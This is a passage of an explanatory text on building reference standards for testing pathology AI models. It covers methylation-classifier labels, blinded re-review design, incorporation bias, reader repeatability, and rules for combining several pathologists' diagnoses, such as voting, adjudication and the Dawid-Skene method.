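Methylation profiling of brain tumours itself relies on a machine-learning classifier, which compares a tumour's methylation at hundreds of thousands of points on the DNA with the patterns of known tumours. Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, describe version 12.8 of the most widely used classifier, developed in Heidelberg. They trained it on 7,495 profiles from 184 subclasses. It gives each subclass a probability, and these add up to 1.

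The classifier assigned 95% of profiles to the right subclass in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. However, the researchers had discovered many of the subclasses by looking for clusters in methylation data. The 95% therefore measures how consistently the classifier recognises these groups, not whether each group is a separate disease. Several of the researchers also co-founded a company that sells the classifier.

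The score needs a cut-off, and experts have used different ones. Sill and colleagues recommend 0.9, applied to families of related subclasses. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* cites 0.84 as the best balance of sensitivity and specificity in earlier work, and counts anything below 0.3 as "no match". The choice has a large effect on small biopsies, as the scores of the 232 needle samples in *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* show:

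| Lowest score accepted | Samples with a label | Samples without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 130 (56%) | 102 |
| 0.84 | 143 (62%) | 89 |
| 0.3 | 210 (91%) | 22 |

The suggested class can be correct even when its score is low. *DNA methylation‐based profiling of bone and soft tissue tumours* tested a similar classifier for sarcomas on 820 samples. The classifier gave no prediction for 321 of them because their scores were too low, but the class it suggested was correct for 144 of those 321. The samples without a prediction tended to contain a smaller share of tumour cells.

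A high score can also be misleading. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* found that two classifiers occasionally gave confident labels to non-tumour tissue. In the same study, methylation agreed with the integrated diagnosis in 66 of 75 brain and spinal tumours (88%).

Some evidence favours methylation when it conflicts with tissue appearance. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* profiled 240 childhood tumours in Sweden, and 78% had a confident methylation result, with a score of at least 0.84. This result contradicted the original diagnosis in 6% of all cases. An experienced neuropathologist re-evaluated these cases blind, and the results favoured methylation.

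Researchers can avoid some doubtful labels by using broader categories. If a tumour scores 0.50 for one subclass and 0.45 for another in the same family, its subclass is uncertain but its family score is 0.95. Researchers could reasonably count it as an error if an AI names the wrong family, but not if it chooses the other subclass.

### Hetairos

In *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026) used this classifier to label slides for an AI that reads only H&E. Hetairos sorts brain and spinal tumours into 102 subtypes, made by merging the classifier's 184 subclasses. The researchers trained and tested it on more than 11,000 slides from 9,606 patients at 11 centres. It can also use the patient's age and the tumour's location.

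Jin and colleagues handled uncertain methylation results differently in training and testing. Training cases could have scores as low as 0.3, but those below 0.8 needed other molecular findings to support their class. The main tests required a score above 0.8. In the six outside collections with matched methylation data, 1,666 of 2,250 slides met this requirement, so the main results exclude 26% of those slides. The researchers report results for low-scoring outside slides separately and warn that the methylation labels for these slides may differ from the final diagnosis. Two smaller collections, with 100 slides in total, had no methylation data and took their labels from integrated diagnoses.

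The paper contains results against several kinds of reference:

| Test set | Reference | Hetairos's first answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,102 slides from Heidelberg | Methylation class, score above 0.8 | 75% |
| 1,796 slides from other centres | Mostly methylation class, score above 0.8 | 68% |
| 3,110 slides from a public brain tumour atlas | Diagnosis from tissue appearance | About 68% |
| 210 new cases that needed molecular testing | Integrated diagnosis | 155/210 (74%) |
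| 96 cases with too little tissue for methylation | Integrated diagnosis from other evidence | 76/96 (79%) |
| 50 cases with a low methylation score | Other molecular tests | 27/50 (54%) |

The sets contain different tumours, so the choice of reference can't account for all of the variation. The 210 new cases allow a better comparison because they all have an integrated diagnosis, made by neuropathologists who did not see Hetairos's answers. Hetairos gave its first answer a probability above 0.5 in 133 of these cases and was right in 120 (90%). It was right in 100 of the 106 that had a high methylation score (94%) and in 20 of the other 27 (74%). Requiring a clear methylation result would therefore have raised the reported accuracy from 90% to 94% by removing harder cases, as often happens when researchers drop unclassifiable cases.

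Jin and colleagues also compared Hetairos with five neuropathologists on 210 Heidelberg slides kept out of training, again using the methylation class as the reference. Each neuropathologist chose up to three diagnoses from a list of the 102 subtypes. Their first choice was correct 30% of the time on average (range 18% to 36%), compared with 68% for Hetairos. When a match with any of the three choices counted as correct, the neuropathologists averaged 50% and Hetairos scored 84%.

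The AI and the neuropathologists both received only the H&E image, and the neuropathologists had worked with methylation classes before. The comparison was therefore a fair test of which could better predict a methylation class from H&E.

The comparison between Hetairos and neuropathologists was not a fair test of who is better at diagnosing brain tumours. Hetairos was trained on 4,803 slides with methylation labels from the same hospital, whereas neuropathologists normally use H&E to decide which stains and molecular tests to order. Some of the 102 subtypes differ mainly in their DNA, and a neuropathologist who recognised a medulloblastoma but chose the wrong molecular group would have got no credit. The test set also contained only one to three slides of each subtype, so rare tumours made up a far larger share of cases than they do in a hospital. This didn't always favour Hetairos, which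 did no better than the neuropathologists on subtypes with fewer than ten training cases.

The result shows that H&E slides contain information about methylation that the neuropathologists could not use. To find out whether Hetairos improves diagnosis, researchers would need to give neuropathologists their usual stains and clinical details, have them diagnose cases with and without the AI, and compare both sets of answers with the integrated diagnosis.

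### Predicting one alteration from H&E

The ASCO Post's *Accuracy of Molecular Inference–Based AI Model for CNS Tumor Diagnosis* describes Neuropath-AI, another recent model for brain tumours. Its developers trained it on 5,835 samples to infer molecular features from whole-slide images. The reference was again methylation profiling, with 52 tumour types. Its overall accuracy is not directly comparable with that of Hetairos, which has 102 categories, because there are fewer ways to be wrong with 52.

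For a model that infers a single feature, such as loss of 1p and 19q, researchers could use FISH or sequencing as the reference. The 281 IDH-mutant tumours tested with both methods show how much the choice would matter:

| AI's answers | Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to sequencing | Sequencing | 100% | 100% |
| Identical to sequencing | FISH | 94.6% (139/147) | 100% |
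| Identical to FISH | FISH | 100% | 100% |
| Identical to FISH | Sequencing | 100% | 94.4% (134/142) |

If sequencing is right about the eight disputed tumours, an AI that learned to reproduce FISH's mistakes would look perfect in a study that uses FISH as the reference, and a better AI would appear to miss one oligodendroglioma in 18. If a collection combines FISH labels from one hospital with sequencing labels from another, the AI's measured accuracy could also differ between the hospitals even if it reads their slides equally well.

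The result of a molecular test also depends on which tissue is sampled. A laboratory usually extracts DNA from one part of a tumour, while the AI may read a slide from another. Jin and colleagues merged the methylation subtypes of glioblastoma partly because they can vary within a single tumour. In meningiomas of intermediate risk, Hetairos frequently marked some areas as benign, and a stain for dividing cells was weaker in those areas. The AI and the assay could therefore give different results and both be right about the tissue they examined. Researchers can reduce this problem by marking on the H&E slide where the DNA came from and recording the percentage of tumour cells in that area.

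### Should a molecular result override the microscope?

The main argument for letting molecular results override tissue appearance is that they can better predict the course of the disease. *From Theory to Practice* explains that patients whose astrocytic tumours look low-grade but have normal IDH genes survive much less time than patients with IDH-mutant tumours. Diagnosing patients with normal IDH genes by appearance could leave them undertreated.

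Molecular results can also prevent overtreatment. Sill and colleagues examined 96 childhood tumours that pathologists had diagnosed as high-grade gliomas, and methylation profiling assigned 22% of them to a lower-grade class with a score of at least 0.9. An earlier analysis of the same group had found better outcomes in patients whose tumours were reclassified this way as low-grade, although the median follow-up was only two and a half years.

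Those who want appearance to keep more weight point out that the molecular criteria can be too broad. Under a 2021 rule, for example, a TERT promoter mutation alone can make an astrocytoma with normal IDH genes a glioblastoma. *EGFR and TP53 mutations refine prognostic stratification of IDH-wildtype astrocytomas* notes that experts introduced these criteria as provisional and that later studies have questioned whether the TERT mutation alone is sufficient. cIMPACT-NOW, an international group that proposes updates between editions of the classification, now recommends against diagnosing glioblastoma from this mutation alone when the tumour looks low-grade. A letter in response, *RE: Comments on cIMPACT‐NOW Update 11*, calls the recommendation prudent because it could spare some patients excessive treatment.

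According to *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5*, the group similarly advises interpreting a methylation result together with the scan, the clinical history, the tissue and other molecular findings. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* reports that the group also asks laboratories to state the classifier's version, the score and whether the tumour matched a class, only a family, or neither.

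In a validation study, the case for letting a molecular result override appearance is stronger when the current definition of the disease requires that result and the assay worked on tissue with enough tumour cells. A methylation score that merely conflicts with the other evidence is a weaker reason to change a label.

Definitions will continue to change, so researchers should store each test result along with the final label. Suppose a test set contains 100 glioblastomas, and 10 of them look low-grade and have that label only because of a TERT mutation. An AI that labels all 100 as glioblastoma has 100% sensitivity under the 2021 rules. Under the newer recommendation, 10 of those answers are false positives. If researchers have stored the IDH, TERT, EGFR and chromosome results, they can relabel the cases and recalculate the AI's accuracy without retesting the tissue.

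## Running a blinded re-review

Even with stains and molecular tests, pathologists still have to read the slides and decide what all the results mean together. In a blinded re-review, they diagnose the cases afresh without seeing the AI's output, the original report or each other's answers. Blinding stops them from copying mistakes already made by other people or the AI, although they can still be wrong.

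### The order of work

1. The researchers choose pathologists who regularly diagnose the tissue in question, and who neither wrote the original reports nor helped to develop the AI. The number of readers depends on how the study will combine their answers.
2. They give the readers written criteria, a fixed list of possible answers that includes "cannot tell from this material", and practice cases from outside the test set.
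3. They put the cases in a different random order for each reader and remove any names, dates or file labels that could give away the diagnosis.
4. They decide which information each reader may see, and when.
5. Each reader works alone and records a diagnosis and a confidence rating for every case before moving on to the next.
6. Somebody outside the development team locks the labels and the AI's outputs in separate dated files, and only then compares them. If a label changes later, the researchers keep the old one and record the reason.

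Pathologists need the written criteria in step 2 because they don't all use the same words. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 US pathologists to diagnose skin biopsies that ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, without standard definitions. The pathologists used an average of 10 different terms per case. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms. Many of the terms implied the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes, from I (little or no risk) to V (the more advanced invasive melanomas).

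The mix of cases can also influence readers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, made new reference labels for 50 knee X-rays that a public dataset had sorted into arthritis and no arthritis. They added 10 images chosen to include more doubtful cases, so that the three readers would not expect every X-ray to be clearly one or the other.

The lock in step 6 protects against selective correction. Researchers who see the AI's results first may question only the labels that count against it, and correcting those labels can hardly lower its score.

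### What to hide from the readers

Hiding information prevents a bias but also takes away something that could help the reader:

| Information | Risk if readers see it | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | They move towards the AI's answer, which raises its measured accuracy | A prompt to look at something they missed |
| Original report | They repeat its mistakes | Findings from a pathologist who saw the whole specimen |
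| Other readers' answers | They agree too easily, which conceals doubtful cases | A chance to correct an oversight |
| Clinical history | They expect a certain diagnosis and read the slide accordingly | Facts that change what the same cells mean |
| IHC and molecular results | They see features on H&E that they would otherwise have missed or doubted | Evidence that the diagnosis may require |

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how AI output affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI's estimate. In 7% of the assisted readings, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had almost as much weight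 as the expert's own first estimate.

Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary changes of mind. The experts became more accurate on average with the AI's help, which is a good reason to use it in a hospital. But even a helpful AI causes a problem in a reference standard, because its answers influence what the study counts as correct.

The best evidence on how seeing the original report affects re-reviewers comes from a randomized trial led by Joann Elmore, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). 149 specialists in skin pathology each read 18 biopsies and reread them at least a year later. For a random subset of the second readings, they saw another specialist's diagnosis that was either more or less severe than their own first answer. Compared with seeing no prior diagnosis, seeing a more severe one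 made them 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own, and seeing a less severe one made them 1.38 times as likely to lower it.

According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, even specialists whose first diagnosis was correct were almost twice as likely to raise its severity after seeing a more severe one. The trends were similar among specialists who had said that prior diagnoses did not influence them at all. Researchers should therefore remove the old report instead of asking reviewers to ignore it.

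Hiding the other readers' answers has a less obvious benefit. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, compared two ways of getting three opinions on 100 skin biopsies. In one, the three pathologists worked independently. In the other, the second and third pathologists saw the earlier diagnoses. The researchers took the majority answer, or the middle one if all three differed, and compared it with an expert panel's diagnosis:

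| | Independent readers | Readers who saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Combined answer correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, when the combined answer was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Blinding made no clear difference to accuracy. A single reader was correct 65.3% of the time. But blinding made unanimous answers somewhat more trustworthy. Based on these figures, a unanimous answer was wrong about 12% of the time with blinding and 15% without it. Blinding also left more disagreements on record, which researchers can use to identify doubtful cases.

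Kerr and colleagues suggest that readers work blind first, then discuss any case on which they disagree. Researchers should collect confidence ratings before that discussion. In the sequential group, third readers felt more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, and some of those unanimous diagnoses were wrong.

### The problem of clinical history and stains

Hiding the clinical history makes the reading unlike ordinary practice. A pathologist normally knows the patient's age and where the tissue came from, and the diagnosis can depend on both. For example, harmless moles on the genitals or the soles of the feet can have features that would suggest melanoma elsewhere on the body.

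*The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* (Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of clinical information by releasing it in stages. Ten pathologists first read slides of 99 suspicious skin lesions with no other information. They then received the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, then the clinical diagnosis, then a photograph, and finally a magnified image of the skin surface. They recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it at each of the five stages.

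All ten pathologists agreed on 36 cases at the first stage and on 51 at the last. Kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and "unknown" answers fell from 32 to one. Of the 87 changes in diagnosis, 49 came after the pathologists learned the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. In one case, a lesion on the leg of a 20-year-old woman, three of the ten initially diagnosed melanoma, but all ten called it benign once they had the full history.

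The study had no independent reference standard, so it can't show that the later answers were better. A misleading history could also have produced more agreement by leading several pathologists to the same mistake.

The same staged method would work well in a study of AI. Readers would first diagnose from the H&E slide alone and lock that answer, then do the same after receiving the history, and again after receiving the IHC and molecular results. The first answer shows what a person can recognise in the image the AI receives. The last answer is usually the better reference for the patient's disease, and it is the only adequate one for a tumour that the current classification defines by its DNA.

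Staged reading takes longer, and a reader who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Researchers could check for this reluctance by giving a second group of readers all the information at once.

The clinical history and stains can also reveal the original diagnosis. A request form might read "known melanoma, check margins", and the reader can infer from a set of melanoma stains that somebody suspected melanoma. Researchers can limit the history to what the doctor knew before the biopsy and have the laboratory run the same stains on every case of a given type.

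### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated helps form the reference standard. It is a particular risk with frozen sections, because the frozen slide the AI reads is also part of the evidence for the final diagnosis.

In a hypothetical example, an AI reads frozen slides from 100 brain tumours and names 90 correctly. The hospital's pathologists see its answers during surgery and have them on file when they write the final reports. For six of the ten errors, the permanent sections clearly show a different tumour, and the pathologists correct the diagnosis. For the other four, the later evidence is ambiguous and they keep the AI's answer. The reference standard now contains the same four mistakes as the AI, so the AI's measured accuracy is 94% instead of 90%.

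Concealing the AI's output from the pathologists prevents this, but the AI and the pathologists may still examine the same frozen slide. In a small biopsy, that slide can contain much of the tumour. If ice crystals have made lymphoma cells look like glioma cells, the AI and a pathologist can make the same mistake even if the pathologist never sees the AI's output. Statisticians call this tendency to err on the same cases conditional dependence, and it raises measured accuracy in the same way.

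The safest reference comes from permanent sections, IHC and molecular tests, read by pathologists who have seen neither the frozen slide nor the AI's answer. When only the frozen slide contains the lesion, a blinded pathologist has to read it, and the researchers should mark those cases so that they can calculate the AI's accuracy with and without them.

An AI can also share the reference standard's errors if it was trained on labels from the same source. Baltay and colleagues asked 51 high-school students to label the 50 knee X-rays with and without help from an AI. The AI had learned from other images in the same public dataset, so it could have picked up systematic mistakes in its labels. A student who accepted such a mistake would then score higher than one who noticed it.

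The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the dataset's labels. The blinded readers considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the blinded readers' labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the images that the blinded readers could not classify, where the dataset's labels were least certain. This doesn't prove that the labels exaggerated the benefit, because a real improvement is harder to detect with only 27 images and the blinded readers often disagreed about the exact grade (kappa 0.18).

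### Repeat readings by the same pathologist

A blinded reader may read the same case differently on another day. To measure this, researchers show the reader some of the cases twice. The consistency between the two readings is called repeatability, or intraobserver agreement.

Elmore and colleagues had 118 of their pathologists reread the same glass slides at least eight months later. The slides came in a new random order, and the researchers did not tell the pathologists that they had seen them before. The pathologists put a slide in the same class 66.9% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the class they had chosen first:

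| First answer | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|
| Class I (for example, an ordinary mole) | 76.7% |
| Class II (moderately abnormal) | 35.2% |
| Class III (severely abnormal, or melanoma confined to the top layer of skin) | 59.5% |
| Class IV (early invasive melanoma) | 63.2% |
| Class V (more advanced invasive melanoma) | 82.6% |

If an AI reproduced a pathologist's second set of answers exactly, it would score 67% against the same pathologist's first set. The test contained far more intermediate lesions than pathologists see in ordinary hospital work, where repeatability is probably higher.

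Readers change their answers less often on a narrower task. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes pathologists who scored 15 samples on each of two days during a training course. Doctors use PD-L1, a protein, to help decide whether to give immunotherapy. Across 4,441 pairs of readings, the pathologists changed their answer in 4.1% when the question was whether at least 1% of tumour cells stained, and in 8.6% when the cut-off was 50%. Some may have remembered their answers from the first day, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

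Researchers try to prevent this with a washout, an interval between readings that gives the reader time to forget. Two weeks is a common choice. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, a test of a slide scanner, used a washout of more than 14 days, citing guidelines from the College of American Pathologists.

Two weeks is probably too short for pathologists to forget every case. Campbell, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design*, showed three pathologists a set of slides and later showed them 60 of those slides mixed with 60 new ones. After two weeks, the pathologists recognised 26, 22 and 24 of the 60 old slides, or 40% overall. After four weeks, they recognised 31%. A pathologist who recognises a slide may not remember its diagnosis, but the second reading is less certain to be independent.

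The review *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* describes a gap of seven weeks between readings as adequate and recommends showing the images in a different random order each time. When a study compares readings with and without AI, half the readers should start with the AI and half without it, so that memory and practice affect both conditions equally. The scanner study also rotated the images to a different angle for each session.

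More readers may drop out during a longer washout. Baltay and colleagues lost 17 of their 68 students over 28 days. Over many months, pathologists may also gain experience or adopt new criteria, and researchers could mistake the resulting changes for inconsistency. *Validation of digital microscopy* adds that readers should have the same sections, stains and patient information each time, because otherwise a different answer may only reflect different evidence.

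A re-review doesn't need to include every case. In a study of 300 cases, a reader might see 60 again, chosen at random within each diagnosis. If the reader changes six of the 60 answers, the estimated rate of change is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. A low rate suggests that the reader is consistent, but a reader who always misinterprets the same feature will also have a low rate.

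### When pathologists label with an AI's suggestions

Pathologists sometimes create labels by correcting an algorithm's suggestions, which can take less time than marking every cell themselves. NuCLS, a public collection of labelled cell nuclei from breast cancer slides, includes images that the same pathologists labelled both with and without suggestions.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, reanalysed the answers of five of these pathologists for 1,144 selected nuclei. Each answer recorded whether the pathologist had detected a nucleus at a given point. Olayinka compared these answers with those of HoVer-Net, an AI that had not produced the suggestions.

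Average agreement with HoVer-Net was 0.547 in both conditions. However, many individual answers had changed. The 5,188 pairs of readings available for both conditions divide as follows:

| | Matched HoVer-Net with suggestions | Differed from HoVer-Net with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched without suggestions** | 2,326 | 503 |
| **Differed without suggestions** | 515 | 1,844 |

In 1,018 pairs (19.6%), the pathologist switched between matching HoVer-Net and differing from it. The average barely changed because 515 switches were towards HoVer-Net and 503 were away from it. A stable average therefore does not show that the two sets of labels are interchangeable.

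The suggestions may not have caused all of the switches, or even most of them. Pathologists change their answers without AI too, and without a second unassisted round, this analysis can't show how often these five would have done so. The unassisted round always came first, so practice could also have affected the later answers. The pathologists left more readings blank in the assisted round (9.0% against 1.6%), and those cases are missing from the table.

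The nuclei also came from only five slides, one per patient. When Olayinka left out one slide at a time, the estimated agreement ranged from about 0.50 to 0.65, so the estimate of 0.547 may not hold for other patients. The difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero whichever slide was left out.

The results also don't show that it is safe to test an AI on labels made with its own suggestions. HoVer-Net gained no direct advantage when a pathologist accepted a suggestion, because the suggestion came from another system. If the AI being tested also made the suggestions, every wrong suggestion that a pathologist accepts is scored as correct.

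### Why perfect agreement doesn't show correctness

AI assistance can also make pathologists agree with each other more often. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists scored stains for 50 breast cancers by eye. Four weeks later, they scored them again with software that outlined the tumour, marked the stained cells and calculated a score. For HER2, grouped into negative (0 or 1+), 2+ and 3+, their kappa rose from 0.46 to 1.00 and their raw agreement rose from 71% to 100%.

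Two pathologists can reach a kappa of 1.00 either by always being right or by always accepting the software's answer. If the software misclassified 7 of 49 tumours and both pathologists accepted all 49 answers, their kappa would still be 1.00, but their accuracy would be 86%.

In the study, the software's HER2 category differed from the original clinical report in 7 of 49 cases. Two pathologists had signed each report, but nobody rechecked them for the study, so either the software or the report could have been wrong. In situ hybridization could have helped settle the 2+ cases, but the researchers did not perform it systematically.

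Solass and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists may have anchored on the software's scores. The assisted round always came second, so familiarity with the cases may also have made the scores more consistent. The research team included staff of Indica Labs, which makes the software. Researchers could test whether the assisted scores were also more accurate by counting HER2 gene copies in all 50 tumours, with the technicians blinded to both sets of scores.

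## Turning several pathologists' readings into one label

Pathologists who read the same slide blind often give different diagnoses. An accuracy study usually needs one answer per case, so researchers have to choose the readers and a rule for combining their readings. Either choice can change an AI's score even if the slides and the AI's answers stay the same.

### How often pathologists disagree

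Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, using one H&E slide per case. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists had set the reference diagnoses. They first read every case alone, then met to discuss the ones on which they differed. The 115 participants matched the reference in 5,194 of 6,900 readings (75.3%), but agreement varied widely between categories:

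| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer confined to the ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Breast lesions form a continuum that pathologists have to divide into categories. Atypia is a middle category, so a reader can mistake it for either a less severe or a more severe lesion. The researchers deliberately made atypia 30% of the test set, although it makes up only 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. Overall agreement is therefore probably higher in ordinary work than in the study. The participants also had no written definitions and could not order extra stains.

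The three experts disagreed too. Before their discussions, they were unanimous on 180 of the 240 cases (75%). Their first answers matched the final reference 90.3% of the time overall and 80% for atypia. Both rates probably overstate the experts' accuracy, because each expert helped to set the reference.

For HER2 stains, Albuquerque and colleagues cite studies in which agreement on the four scores ranged from 28.8% to 94.2%. The lower figure comes from a study at 15 institutions. Such figures are hard to compare because studies differ in how many readers they use and how they measure agreement.

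### Voting, discussion and adjudication

The same three readings can produce different labels under different rules:

| Three readings of one biopsy | Majority | Unanimity | Median | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypia, atypia, DCIS | Atypia | No label | Atypia | DCIS |
| Benign, atypia, DCIS | No label | No label | Atypia | DCIS |
| DCIS, DCIS, invasive | DCIS | No label | DCIS | Invasive |

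A majority vote is simple and removes an occasional slip by one reader. It gives no answer when all three readers differ, and it gives the wrong one when only one reader notices something small but important. In the breast study, for example, one biopsy was mostly DCIS but contained a tiny area of invasive cancer, which two of the three experts missed at first. A vote would have labelled the case DCIS, and the experts corrected this only because they discussed the case.

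Votes are harder to count when readers also have to find the objects they are labelling. In *Towards comprehensive cellular characterisation of H&E slides* (Adjadj, Bannier and colleagues, 2025), two or three pathologists marked the cell nuclei in each small image, and the researchers kept a nucleus only if at least two had marked it. A majority vote then decided the cell type. If no type had a majority, the researchers kept every type a pathologist had chosen and adjusted the scoring. Requiring two marks removes stray marks but also real nuclei that only one pathologist noticed, so an AI that finds such a nucleus will appear to have made a false positive.

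Requiring unanimity produces labels that few people would dispute, but it leaves many cases unlabeled. In a test of a HER2 scoring program, five breast specialists scored 120 slides. All five agreed on 53 slides (44.2%), and four of the five agreed on another 39, according to Targeted Oncology (2025). For the "high-confidence" reference described in *Fully Automated Artificial Intelligence Solution*, the researchers accepted any score given by at least four specialists, which left 28 slides (23%) without a high-confidence score. The program matched 92.1% of the high-confidence scores, but this figure excludes the slides on which the specialists disagreed most.

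At the other extreme, researchers can apply the "either positive" rule to readers, accepting a finding if any of them reports it. *HER2‐Ultralow* concerns patients with advanced breast cancer whose tumours had originally scored 0. In about three in five, at least one pathologist found enough faint staining to call the tumour ultralow. The rule helps find everyone who might benefit from a drug, but each extra reader, like each extra test, adds false positives. If each reader wrongly reports staining in 10% of blank tumours, and their errors are independent, three readers will mislabel 27% of them.

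The median suits ordered categories, such as grades, and always gives an answer when the number of readers is odd. It makes no sense for diagnoses such as glioma, lymphoma and metastasis, which have no order. It can also hide a serious disagreement. Scores of 0, 1+ and 3+ have the same median as three scores of 1+, but the gap between 0 and 3+ suggests that somebody misread the slide or looked at a different part of the tumour.

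Discussion lets a reader point out what the others overlooked, as with the invasive cancer. But it is slow, and the breast experts held four full-day meetings, partly to settle their disagreements. A confident or senior member can also persuade the others of a wrong answer, which can't be detected from the final label unless the readers recorded their own diagnoses before the discussion.

Sending disagreements to a senior adjudicator takes less time. Suppose two readers are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they will agree on 82, of which 81 are right and one is wrong. The adjudicator reads only the other 18. The final accuracy depends on how well the adjudicator does on those:

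- If the adjudicator is right in 95% of the disputed cases, overall accuracy is 81 + 17.1, or 98.1%.
- If the disputed cases are harder and the adjudicator is right in only 70%, it is 81 + 12.6, or 93.6%.

When an adjudicator settles disagreements between two readers, the label in each disputed case is one person's opinion. Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*, therefore ask researchers to state what qualifies the adjudicator as more expert than the other readers. If both readers make the same mistake, the case never reaches the adjudicator.

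### When readers make the same mistake

Combining readers improves accuracy most when their errors are independent. If three readers are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question and err independently, all three are right in 0.9³, or 72.9%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right in 97.2% of cases.

Now suppose that 5% of cases mislead all three readers, perhaps because the slide shows an unusual form of the disease. Each reader's overall accuracy stays at 90% if they are right in 90/95, or 94.7%, of the remaining cases. If their errors in those cases are independent, the majority is right in 99.2% of them. But the majority is wrong in every misleading case, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99.2%, or 94.2%. The proportion of wrong labels has more than doubled, from 2.8% to 5.8%, although no reader has become less accurate.

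| | All errors independent | 5% of cases mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 94.9% |

Extra readers can't raise the accuracy above 95% in the right-hand column. Requiring unanimity doesn't help either. The three readers would be unanimous in about 86% of cases, and 5.8% of those labels would be wrong, the same proportion as with a majority vote. The misleading cases all meet the unanimity requirement because every reader gives the same wrong answer.

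Adding readers may help much less than it would if their errors were independent. In the skin biopsy study by Kerr and colleagues, three independent readers were only about four percentage points more accurate than one.

Readers can make the same errors because they trained at the same hospital, follow the same textbook, examine the same poor section or use the same tool. When medical students used scoring software tested by Solass and colleagues, their agreement on whether a tumour exceeded a 15% cut-off for Ki67, a marker of dividing cells, rose from 50% to 94%, but this doesn't show that their answers became more accurate.

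Researchers can reduce shared errors by recruiting readers from different institutions and by adding evidence that doesn't depend on the H&E slide, such as a molecular test. Training can remove careless differences between readers, but if the training material contains a mistake, they all learn it.

### Weighting readers by their reliability

A majority vote gives a careful reader and a careless one equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each reader's reliability and weights the answers accordingly, without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. It assumes that every reader has fixed error rates. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the Dawid–Skene method works as follows:

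1. Give each case a provisional label, usually the majority answer.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate each reader's sensitivity and specificity and the proportion of cases that are positive.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each case is positive, given which readers called it positive and which called it negative.
4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, then step 3, until the figures stop changing.

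The method gives a probability for each case and an estimate of each reader's accuracy. With more than two diagnoses, it estimates how often each reader gives each possible answer for each true diagnosis.

Suppose the method estimates that reader A has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, that readers B and C have 70% for both, and that half the cases are cancer. On one slide, A reports cancer while B and C report benign tissue. This combination would occur in 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 8.55%, of cancers and in 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 2.45%, of benign cases. The probability of cancer is 8.55/(8.55 + 2.45), or 78%, so the slide is labeled cancer even though most of the readers called it benign. If 20% of the cases were cancer, the probability would be 47% and the label would be benign.

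The method can fail badly when readers share errors, because it assumes their errors are independent. If B and C learned the same wrong criterion from the same teacher, they will often agree and outvote A. The method will then overestimate their reliability and underestimate A's, and repeating the steps may reinforce the mistake.

With three readers and two possible diagnoses, the data can't show whether the readers' errors are independent. The eight possible combinations of answers give seven independent frequencies, and the method needs all seven to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and the proportion of positive cases. With only two readers, there are more unknowns than the data can determine.

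Fixed error rates are also unrealistic, since a pathologist may read obvious cancers reliably but not borderline ones. The estimates become unstable if each reader sees few cases or a diagnosis is rare. Researchers can check the weights by including some cases whose diagnosis another test has already established.

### Who sits on the panel

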